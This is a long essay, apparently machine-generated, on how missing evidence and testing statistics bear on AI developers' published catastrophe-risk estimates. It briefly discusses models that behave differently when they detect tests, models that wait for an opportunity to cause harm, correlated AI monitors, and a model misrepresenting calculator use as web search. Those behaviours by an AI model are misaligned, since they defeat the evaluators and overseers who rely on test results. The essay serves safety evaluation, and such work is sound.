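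In *Against normative defeat* (2021), Nikolaj Nottelmann concludes that normative defeat would be much stranger than its defenders recognise. He thinks the people in these examples keep their knowledge or justification but are lucky to have it or don't deserve it, much as an heir can spend a fortune she didn't earn. Similarly, the developer's estimate could fit its evidence perfectly while the developer deserves no credit for that.

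Matheson's answer is similar but does more to explain what is wrong with the belief. He remains an evidentialist but adds a standard he calls robust justification. A belief is robustly justified if it fits the believer's evidence and she has been responsible in gathering evidence on the matter. Jackie's belief about the apples is justified but not robustly justified. An evidentialist can therefore criticise the belief itself while holding that a list Jackie never read doesn't change what she ought to believe at the checkout.

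One advantage of robust justification is its stability. Matheson imagines Lenny, a lawyer who hasn't read the law that would clear his clients. They leave a message dismissing him, then call back and cancel it before he hears it. On Goldberg's theory, Lenny's belief that they are liable regains its justification when they leave the message and loses it again when they cancel it, even though he knows about neither call. Robust justification doesn't change with the calls, because it depends on how Lenny has investigated.

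Matheson's standard also applies to people who are too quick to find fault. Edith, an editor, has found errors in every manuscript she has handled. Her employer expects her to read each new one before reporting whether it needs changes. Without opening the latest manuscript, she reports that it has errors, but it happens to be flawless. Her belief fitted her evidence, but her report led others to assume she had read the manuscript. An evaluator who declares a new model unsafe because all the earlier ones were would make the same mistake.

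Goldberg (2024) acknowledges in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that normative defeat remains a minority view. Matheson's account fits the release example better. The 0.1% estimate was justified, but the developer had not investigated responsibly, and anyone could establish both facts on release day without guessing what the test would have found.

### Evidence that would have pointed the wrong way

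Evidence that a person hasn't obtained can be misleading. Harman (1973), in *Thought, Selections*, describes a library detective who sees Tom, whom he knows well, steal a book. The detective testifies at a hearing and leaves before Tom's mother says that Tom was thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. She is lying, but nobody at the hearing knows it. Harman thinks the detective no longer knows that Tom stole the book, even though he is right and hasn't heard what the mother said.

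Harman then supposes that everyone at the hearing knows that the mother is a pathological liar and that Buck is imaginary. In this version the detective does know, although hearing only what she said would still have shaken his confidence. In another pair of cases, Donald is in Italy and writes letters meant to convince you that he is in San Francisco. Harman thinks you don't know where Donald is if the letters are lying unopened on your table, but you do if Donald never posted them. Harman admits that he can't state a rule for which evidence undermines knowledge.

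Philosophers have used these cases to support normative defeat. Goldberg points out that Harman took them to show a loss of knowledge and would have said that the detective's justification survived. Goldberg thinks that this middle position is unstable, and that evidence of this kind either doesn't affect knowledge at all or destroys it by destroying justification.

Misleading evidence is common in testing. In the release example, 98 of every 114 flags come from harmless models. If a developer skips the test on a harmless model that would have been flagged, it avoids a result that would have made its estimate less accurate. It would be odd to excuse the developer for that reason, since it didn't know this when it skipped the test. It would also be odd to say that a false alarm that never occurred had undermined the developer's justification. The case for running the test depends on what the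 developer could expect it to show beforehand, which is the same whichever result the test would have given.

Nathan Ballantyne raises a broader worry about evidence people know they lack. His character Sammy has formed a view about free will from a dozen articles and a couple of books. In a library she notices shelves of works on the subject that she has never opened, some of which argue against her view. Ballantyne asks whether she can reasonably keep her belief. If the amount of unread evidence were enough to defeat a belief, hardly anyone could reasonably believe that smoking causes lung disease, because hardly anyone has read most of the research. The worry becomes serious when Sammy has reason to think that competent people hold evidence which they take to refute her. A developer always lacks most of the possible evidence about its model, and that alone shouldn't trouble it much. But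 if it hears that a capable outside tester found something alarming, and it hasn't read the report, it has evidence about what the report contains and ought to adjust its estimate straight away.

### What a stated probability implies about the search

Harman's cases also led him to propose that people may infer a conclusion only if they also infer that they aren't missing any evidence that would undermine it. He supported this by pointing out that a good scientist tries to make sure she isn't overlooking anything before she accepts a result. If that is right, anyone who announces a conclusion is vouching, usually implicitly, for their search for evidence.

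Benton describes something similar in ordinary speech. Many philosophers think that a person should assert something only if she knows it. This explains why a natural complaint against someone who turns out to be wrong is "But I took it you knew", an example Benton takes from J. L. Austin. Benton adds that the complaint can be fair even if the speaker could never have found out, because she didn't have to say anything.

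A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% claims less than one that says it knows no catastrophe will happen. Read literally, its statement might mean only that the company's evidence supports that number. But hearers infer more than that. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for what hearers infer by assuming that a speaker is trying to be helpful. Someone who says there is a petrol station round the corner implies that, as far as she knows, it is open. Similarly, a developer that publishes a risk figure for its own model implies that it has made the checks a reader would think obvious. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar idea about statements of opinion in the *Omnicare* case.

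How much a figure implies depends on who gives it and how. If a stranger at a party puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, nobody supposes that she has tested anything. If the same number comes from a developer's safety team in a document full of test results, readers will assume that the tests produced it. Decimal places add to the effect, because people don't usually say "0.14%" unless they have calculated something. (Some critics think that nobody should give numbers for such events at all.)

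Goldberg's account of expectations is more useful here than in the dispute over justification. Benton quotes his remark that someone who lacks evidence she should have had exposes her hearers to "an additional risk of falsity and unreliability". One can agree without accepting normative defeat, because the hearers have relied on a search that didn't take place, whether or not the speaker's belief was justified.

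### Weight of evidence

A probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, as John Maynard Keynes pointed out in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way it increases the amount of evidence, which Keynes called the weight of the argument. He was unsure how to measure weight and how much it should matter in decisions.

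Karl Popper turned the point into an objection to treating probabilities as degrees of belief, and called it the paradox of ideal evidence. Before anyone has tossed a particular penny, you might give a probability of 1/2 to its landing heads on some future toss. You then learn that in a million tosses it has landed heads almost exactly half the time. Your probability for that future toss is still 1/2, so the million tosses seem to have taught you nothing, which is absurd.

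The million tosses have changed your other probabilities. Suppose you began by thinking every possible bias of the penny equally likely. Your probability for two heads in a row was then 1/3, more than 1/4, because a first head would have suggested that the penny favours heads. After the million tosses it is almost exactly 1/4, because one more head would be almost no evidence of bias. Your probability for heads on the next toss is still 1/2, but new evidence will hardly change it. Brian Skyrms called this resistance to change resilience.

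The beta distribution is a convenient way to calculate resilience for rare events. Suppose two developers each estimate a 0.1% chance that their own model will do serious damage during a long task. Each describes its uncertainty about the true rate with a distribution written Beta(*a*, *b*). The average of this distribution, *a* / (*a* + *b*), is also the probability of damage on the next task. Every damaging task adds one to *a*, and every harmless task adds one to *b*, so the two numbers are roughly a tally of past experience.

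The first developer has Beta(1, 999) and the second has Beta(100, 99,900). Both averages are 0.1%. Then each model does serious damage once:

(1 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) = 2 / 1,001 ≈ 0.2%

(100 + 1) / (100,000 + 1) = 101 / 100,001 ≈ 0.101%.

| | Beta(1, 999) | Beta(100, 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Range holding the true rate with 95% probability | 0.0025% to 0.37% | 0.081% to 0.12% |
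| Estimate after one damaging task | 0.2% | 0.101% |
| Harmless tasks in a row needed to halve the estimate | 1,000 | 100,000 |

A customer deciding whether to run a single task today should treat the two models alike, since the chance of damage is the same. But if one of them causes an accident tomorrow, the customer needs to know which developer's estimate has doubled. The difference also matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more testing, because the first developer could learn a lot from another thousand tasks and the second almost nothing. If both developers publish only "0.1%", outsiders can't tell the two cases apart.

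These calculations treat every task as the same kind of trial, which can make an estimate look more resilient than it is. An estimate can be resilient to one kind of evidence but not to another. Suppose that all of the second developer's experience comes from test environments, and that its model behaves differently when it detects a test. Another thousand tests would not change the estimate, but a single log from real use might overturn it. Similarly, the estimate in the release example might stay the same after any number of further routine checks, but the one skipped test would change it a great deal. A developer that wants to convey the weight of its evidence should therefore say which findings would change its estimate, and by how much.

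### Selective search

People often suspect an investigator who stops looking as soon as she gets the answer she wants. Bayesians hold that this suspicion is misplaced if she reports everything she found.

Suppose that the developer in the release example can repeat its test, and that each repetition is independent of the others, which is generous to most real tests. It gets four flags and then a clear result. A dangerous model produces that sequence with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.08192, and a harmless one with probability 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009. Starting from a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, Bayes' rule gives

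(0.02 × 0.08192) / (0.02 × 0.08192 + 0.98 × 0.00009) ≈ 95%.

The answer is 95% whether the developer planned exactly five runs or meant to continue until the model passed, because the sequence has the same probabilities under either plan.

Classical statisticians disagree, because they judge a result partly by what else could have happened. Suppose a tester wants to rule out a model failing half the time, and sees three failures in twelve runs. If she had planned twelve runs, a model that fails half the time would have a 7.3% chance of three or fewer failures. If she had planned to stop at the third failure, it would have a 3.3% chance of needing at least twelve runs. Many fields treat a result as significant when this probability is below 5%, so the same twelve runs would be significant under the second plan but not the first. Bayesians reply that the tester's plan had no effect on the model.

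Developers are also limited in how much they can make a dangerous model look harmless by choosing when to stop testing. If a model is dangerous, the chance that its complete test record will ever favour "harmless" by ten to one is at most one in ten, however long testing continues and whatever stopping rule the developer uses. This assumes that the decision to stop depends only on results that appear in the report. If the developer stopped because an engineer saw something frightening in a log, the fact that it stopped is further evidence that readers need to know about.

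When a report is incomplete, readers who reason correctly from what they are told can reach very different estimates. If the developer runs the test up to five times, stops at the first pass, and announces only that the model passed, a reader who assumes a single run will put the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.45%. But a dangerous model has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and a harmless one is almost certain to, so a reader who knew the policy but not the individual results would estimate about 1.4%, three times as high. A reader who knew that the pass had followed four flags would estimate 95%.

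Selective reporting can exaggerate danger too. Suppose an evaluator runs the same test five times and publishes only a single flag. A reader who assumes the test was run once will think it 14% likely that the model is dangerous. A reader who knows this policy but not the other results should put the probability at about 4.7%, because a harmless model has a 41% chance of raising at least one flag in five runs. Readers face the same problem when an evaluator tries a model in forty scenarios and describes only the most alarming one.

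The developer in the release example hid no results, because it never ran the test. How hearers should interpret the missing result depends on why the developer skipped the test. If the developer ran out of time and would have skipped the test whatever it expected to find, the missing result makes its estimate less resilient but gives no reason to think the estimate is too low. If it skipped the test because its staff had a hunch that the model would fail, the decision to skip it is a sign of danger, and 0.1% is too low even as a summary of what the company knew. Hearers can't allow for either possibility if they don't know that the developer skipped the test.

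### When an omission misleads, and whether disclosure helps

Missing evidence makes an estimate misleading when hearers would expect the speaker to have looked for it, it could have changed the estimate substantially, and the speaker doesn't say that it is missing.

Simion's objection shows why the relevant expectation can't simply be the public's. Most people have never heard of the tests that developers run, so they have no expectations about specific tests. They do expect a company to have used the serious methods available to it, and a well-informed hearer can say which methods those are. The condition should refer to that hearer's expectations, because otherwise a developer could escape it by keeping its customers ignorant.

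Whether missing evidence could have changed the estimate should be judged by what people could tell beforehand. A test that would shift the estimate from 0.1% to 0.101% isn't worth mentioning in most reports, even if every competitor runs it. The direction of the change doesn't matter, since a developer that skips a test that would probably have lowered its estimate may frighten people needlessly. Whether a change is material depends on how people use the estimate. An insurer that refuses any risk above 0.5% would care a great deal about a possible rise to 0.70%.

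Disclosure seems an easy remedy, because a speaker can cancel an implicature by contradicting it. A developer could write, "The chance is 0.1%, but we have not run the usual test, which has about a one-in-nine chance of raising our estimate to 0.70%." That would not mislead anyone who read it. A general warning that no assessment is complete isn't enough, because it applies equally to a developer that ran every test and to one that ran none, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart.

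Even if the disclosure is precise, journalists and politicians may repeat "0.1%" without it, much as a newspaper summary shortened the period covered by Hubinger's estimate. A developer can expect this, so it should state what evidence is missing in the same sentence as the estimate, not in an appendix. Sometimes it would do better to publish the range from 0.023% to 0.70% and explain that its estimate would move to one end or the other depending on the test result, because a range is harder to quote without the uncertainty.

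Disclosure also does not reduce the danger itself. If Clifford's shipowner had told the emigrants that nobody had inspected the hull, he would not have deceived them, and some might have stayed ashore. But many of the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm are not the developer's customers and can't opt out of the risk, however candid the developer is. If the developer could have run the test at a reasonable cost but didn't, admitting this answers the charge of misleading people, but they can still complain that it exposed them to a risk it should have checked.

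Relying on disclosure is easier to justify when the evidence is too dangerous to collect or is unavailable, as it often is to outside evaluators. Before testing starts, a developer could go further and publish a list of the tests it plans to run. Readers could then compare the list with the results and ask about any test missing from the results.

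## The mathematics of when to keep looking and what tests can support

A developer needs to know which tests are worth running and how low a risk estimate their results can support. Mathematics can answer part of each question.

### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly summarises the evidence behind it. The developer in the release example could ask the same about replacing 0.1% with 0.70%. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered that people who gather evidence before they decide can expect to decide better. He proved that free evidence never lowers a decision's expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

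The proof is short. Suppose you must choose between several acts, and you could first run an experiment that has two possible results, *e* and *f*. Write V(*a*, *e*) for the expected utility of act *a* if the result is *e*. If you choose without looking, you are stuck with one act whatever the result would have been, so your expected utility is

P(*e*) × V(*a*, *e*) + P(*f*) × V(*a*, *f*),

with the same *a* in both places. If you look first, you can choose the best act for each result:

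P(*e*) × V(best act given *e*, *e*) + P(*f*) × V(best act given *f*, *f*).

Given *e*, the best act is at least as good as the act you would have chosen without the experiment, and the same is true given *f*. So the second sum can't be smaller than the first. The two are equal only if a single act would be best whatever the result. The same reasoning works for any number of results.

The proof assumes that you maximise expected utility and know in advance that you will update by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that looking costs nothing, leaves all your options open and doesn't change what happens. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as it stands and then examines the proof's assumptions. These can fail in obvious ways. For example, a developer that tests a model by letting it act freely on the internet may cause the harm it was testing for.

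Good's proof also assumes that you learn the result for certain, but the theorem holds without this assumption. For example, a tester who reads an ambiguous transcript may become only somewhat more confident that the model misbehaved. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that free evidence of this kind never lowers expected utility either, provided that you update on it using a rule devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

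### What the skipped test was worth

Suppose that releasing the model in the release example would bring $1 billion in benefits, that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, and that keeping the model back is worth nothing. Without the test, the expected gain from release is

$1 billion − 0.1% × $500 billion = $500 million,

so the developer should release. It should release whenever it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 0.2%, the point at which the expected loss equals the benefit.

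After a flag, the developer's estimate would be 0.70%. Release would then have an expected loss of about $2.5 billion, so the developer would keep the model back and gain nothing. After a clear result, its estimate would be 0.023%, and the expected gain from release would be about $887 million. Before running the test, it can therefore expect

88.6% × $887 million + 11.4% × $0 ≈ $786 million.

The test is worth up to $286 million, the difference between $786 million and $500 million, even though 0.1% was the right estimate without it.

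How much the test is worth depends on the cost of a catastrophe:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Best choice without the test | Expected gain without the test | Expected gain with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Release | $900 million | $900 million | Nothing |
| $500 billion | Release | $500 million | $786 million | $286 million |
| $1 trillion | Either | $0 | $686 million | $686 million |
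| $2 trillion | Keep back | $0 | $486 million | $486 million |
| $5 trillion | Keep back | $0 | $0 | Nothing |

The test is most valuable at $1 trillion, where the developer can't otherwise decide. At $100 billion it would release even after a flag, and at $5 trillion it would keep the model back even after a clear result, so in both cases it has no use for the test when making this decision. (The public may still want the result for other reasons.)

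These sums count the harm to everyone, but a company that went bankrupt after a catastrophe would lose only what it owned. If it owned $100 billion, the test would be worth nothing to the company and $286 million to society. A company that considers only its own losses may therefore skip a test it ought to run.

The $286 million has to cover every cost of testing, including delay. Suppose the test takes six weeks, each week of delay costs $20 million, and the work itself costs $5 million. The total is $125 million, so the developer should still run the test. But if the test had more than about a one in 1,750 chance of causing the catastrophe itself, it would do more harm than good on average.

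The same arithmetic shows when to test again, if the runs are independent. After one flag, a clear result on a second run would lower the estimate to about 0.18%, just low enough for release, so the second run is worth about $100 million. After one clear result, a flag on a second run would raise the estimate to the same 0.18%, and the developer would still release, so the second run is worth nothing. A developer that repeats only the tests whose results it dislikes may therefore be acting sensibly, as long as it reports every result.

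Looking only one run ahead can end a search too early. After a clear result, a single extra run is worth nothing, but the option of running the test up to twice more is worth about $59 million, because two further flags would raise the estimate to about 1.1% and stop the release.

### Risk aversion

Good's theorem holds for people who maximise expected utility, but many people are more cautious than that. Lara Buchak (2010) showed in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that looking for more evidence is not always rational for such people, because the evidence might mislead them and the possible gains might not make up for that risk.

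In Buchak's theory, people value a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. Ordinary expected utility uses the chance itself as the weight, while a risk-averse person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of the chance.

Suppose that a developer squares the chances and that a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. Without the test, it withholds the model. After a clear test result, it would value release at about $97 million and go ahead. But before testing, it values the plan of testing and releasing the model if the result is clear at about minus $15 million, because a dangerous model might pass. By its own standards, it therefore does better to refuse the free test and withhold the model.

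Risk aversion doesn't excuse the developer in the release example from testing, since it plans to release its model unless something stops it. If a catastrophe costs $500 billion, a risk-averse developer that squares the chances values release without the test at almost nothing and testing first at about $585 million. The test is worth twice as much to this developer as to one that isn't risk-averse, because a misleading clear result does no extra harm when the developer would have released the model anyway.

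*Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* extends the problem to belief, arguing that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even on purely epistemic grounds. Many people find this hard to accept and could instead reject that kind of risk-avoidance.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a tester runs a model through *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the model fails in a fraction *p* of such trials, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any failure rate so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

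(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 trials pass without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and if 3,000 do, it is about 0.1%. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The rule of three slightly overstates the upper bound for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an exact bound of 13.9% for no events in 20 cases, where the rule gives 15%. Testers who accept less confidence need fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with testing AI control systems, calculates that about 45 clean runs support a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. The rule of three gives 60 runs because it uses 95% confidence.

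The 95% means that a tester who always sets bounds this way will set them below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model's true rate is under the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the trials.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the use the tester wants to draw conclusions about. This is often hard to check from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined safety results of zero or near zero from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model thirty attempts at each. Neither count can simply be used as *n*. If a developer reports "0%" without saying how many trials it ran, readers can't tell whether it saw no failures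 or rounded down.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) raises a similar concern about statistical bounds on whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task in several steps. These bounds depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and the main risk it identifies is that people will treat the bounds as unconditional claims of safety.

### From failures per trial to catastrophes per year

A developer with 3,000 clean trials might be tempted to announce a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but the 0.1% is an upper bound on failures per trial. To turn it into a yearly chance of catastrophe, the developer needs to know how often people will use the model and how likely each failure is to lead to a catastrophe. If people use the model *N* times a year, it fails in a fraction *f* of uses, and each failure has a chance *c* of causing a catastrophe, then

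yearly chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − *f* × *c*)ᴺ,

which is close to *N* × *f* × *c* when that product is small.

If a system is used a billion times a year and fails 0.1% of the time, the highest rate compatible with the clean trials, it fails a million times a year. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.1% if each failure has a one in a billion chance of causing one, and about 63% if each has a one in a million chance. The 3,000 clean trials are compatible with both answers because they provide no information about *c*. To estimate *c*, the developer has to study what happens after a failure, such as whether anyone would notice it and whether they could stop it.

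The expected number of failures is different from the chance of having at least one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful answer. They point out that it will produce one harmful answer a day on average. But the chance of at least one on a given day is only about 63%, because some days will have several and others none.

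The formula also assumes that every use has the same independent chance of failure. Attackers reuse whatever worked last time, and a model that intends to cause harm may wait until it can succeed. If the trials never include such an opportunity, multiplying their failure rate by the number of uses won't reveal the danger.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before AI developers did. Some safety-critical software had to fail less than once in a billion hours, a requirement that prompted Littlewood and Strigini's earlier work on the subject, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By the rule of three, demonstrating such a rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

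Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could avoid the need for an impractical amount of testing. They found this was true even of models that predict future reliability from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs.

They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, so that a failure in one would not matter. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But programmers may make the same mistakes, and checking for independence at such low rates requires the very testing that the second program was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer that relies on two AI monitors to catch a third model's misbehaviour faces the same difficulty, especially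 if all three were trained on similar data.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose you know only that a program has run for a certain time without failing. Under a standard way of representing ignorance, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. By the same calculation, a model with 3,000 clean trials has about a 50% chance of no failures in its next 3,000 uses, and about a three in a million chance of none in its next billion.

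People know how engineers built the program and how similar programs have performed, so they don't start from complete ignorance. But much of the support for a very low estimate then comes from this background knowledge, and the developer should say so.

A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries has a 99% chance of giving none in 10,000, so a clean record over that many queries hardly distinguishes it from a model that never gives one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, for any budget of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is uninformative, however varied the prompts. It adds that if a model settles on a strategy as soon as it infers that it is being tested, everything the tester sees depends on that one choice, which limits what all the tests together can reveal.

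Testers can also estimate the chance that the next transcript will contain a new kind of failure, using a method that Good published in 1953 and based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose that a tester reads 3,000 transcripts and finds forty kinds of failure, six of them only once. The chance is then roughly 6 in 3,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. Like the rule of three, it bounds only how often new kinds of failure will appear, and a very rare kind could still be catastrophic.

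### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways to estimate the chance of rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. In their tests on small language models, the best method searched for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrected the estimate for having searched.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate what a model will do in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They rely on the fact that a model which refuses a dangerous request nearly every time may still have a small chance of answering it, and that this chance varies from one wording to another. Their method has three steps:

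- For each test query, they measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour.
- They take the ten highest probabilities and put them on a scale where, according to the statistics of extreme values, the most dangerous queries should fall roughly on a straight line as the number of queries grows.
- They extend the line to the number of queries that they expect in deployment.

For example, they can use the worst query in a hundred and the worst in a thousand to predict the worst in 100,000.

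They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very inaccurate. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous mistake.

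These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model produces one particular harmful sentence, which is much quicker to compute than the probability that it gives any harmful answer at all. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the tests, while real models receive billions of queries a day.

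Angell and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to give any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal workings to make an unsafe version, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer a hundred times as often as the original, that answer counts as a hundredth of a case. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

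They also found that harmless-looking wording changes can greatly affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. One open model, Phi-4, had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. When another AI system reworded the question without trying to defeat the safeguards, the chance rose to 19% for the worst of 25 versions. A test that uses only one wording of each question can therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude, however many times the tester repeats it.

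In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in stages. The method needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it. If one prompt in ten produces a very long answer, one in ten of those answers is extremely long, and one in ten of those is almost endless, then the chance of an almost endless answer is one in a thousand. Each stage needs few samples because its event isn't rare among the answers that reached the previous stage. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn that their probabilities don't estimate how often anything will happen in real use.

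*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from a team at OpenAI, describes a test that is closer to real use. The team takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes that model's last reply, and has the new model answer instead. They then compare how often the new model misbehaves in these replays with how often it does after release. The team finalised forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

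OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was that it would use a web tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better for the behaviours whose rates changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

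OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Replays are therefore good evidence about common misbehaviour, but a developer that wants to claim a very low risk of catastrophe has to rely on an argument.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

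Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument for a very low risk gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Let X stand for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. You think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument fails, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does. Then

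P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even a report that calls a catastrophe impossible has only shown that P(X | A) is zero, so you should still think the risk is ten in a million.

The correction matters mainly for very low estimates. With the same chances of error, the developer's 0.1% estimate would rise only to about 0.101%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly argues that when the claimed probability of a scientific experiment causing disaster is low enough, the estimate is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

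Ord and colleagues think a one in 1,000 chance of error is optimistic, even for careful work. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it. An argument with thirty steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of error, has about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake.

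"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible mistakes in a risk estimate into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. An argument that an AI model is safe can fail in the same ways. Its makers may misunderstand how training shapes behaviour, wrongly assume that tests resemble real use, or make a mistake when they score the results.

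The formula needs inputs from elsewhere, and P(X | not A) is especially hard to estimate. In the example above, a value of one in a million would leave the total at one in a million, while a value of 10% would raise it to 101 in a million. One reasonable approach is to ask what you would have believed if nobody had made the argument. If the developer in the release example got a clear result and then learned that the test was broken, its estimate would return to 0.1%. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the test is broken, its estimate after a clear result should be about 0.030%, not 0.023%.

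Doubt about an argument for a very low risk usually raises the estimate. Ord and colleagues argue that if an argument gives a risk of one in a million, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. Doubt lowers very high estimates for the same reason. Suppose an argument gives a 90% chance of catastrophe. If there is a 20% chance that the argument fails, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall estimate falls to 74%.

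Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond doubt that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't apply to advanced AI, because people have described specific ways it could cause a catastrophe.

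Developers can reduce the chance of error by finding a second, independent argument. If each of two arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. In the example above, that would bring the total risk down from 11 in a million to about one in a million. But if both arguments assume that the model doesn't behave differently when tested, and there is a one in 5,000 chance that this assumption is false, the total risk is about three in a million. Adding more arguments that share the assumption won't bring it any lower.

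Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a team to argue that the risk is real. Good's theorem applies to this kind of evidence too. Paying an outsider to look for mistakes is worthwhile if finding one could change the decision. When the claimed risk is already tiny, this may well be a better use of money than another thousand trials.

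## What experiments and incidents show about evidence that was missed

In the release example, one more test would have multiplied the developer's estimate by seven or cut it to less than a quarter. Real findings about AI models can change by similar amounts when testers give a model better tools or more time, score its answers differently, or test a newer version. In 2026, developers also learned of serious incidents months after they happened.

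### Better tools and more computing time

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on ways to improve a model after training, such as giving it a web browser or telling it to think step by step. To compare results from different tasks, they worked out how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If a model with a browser does as well as one without a browser that had five times the training, the browser has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

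A small model called Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, though GPT-3 had been trained with roughly twenty times as much computing power. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computing power as Toolformer's original training.

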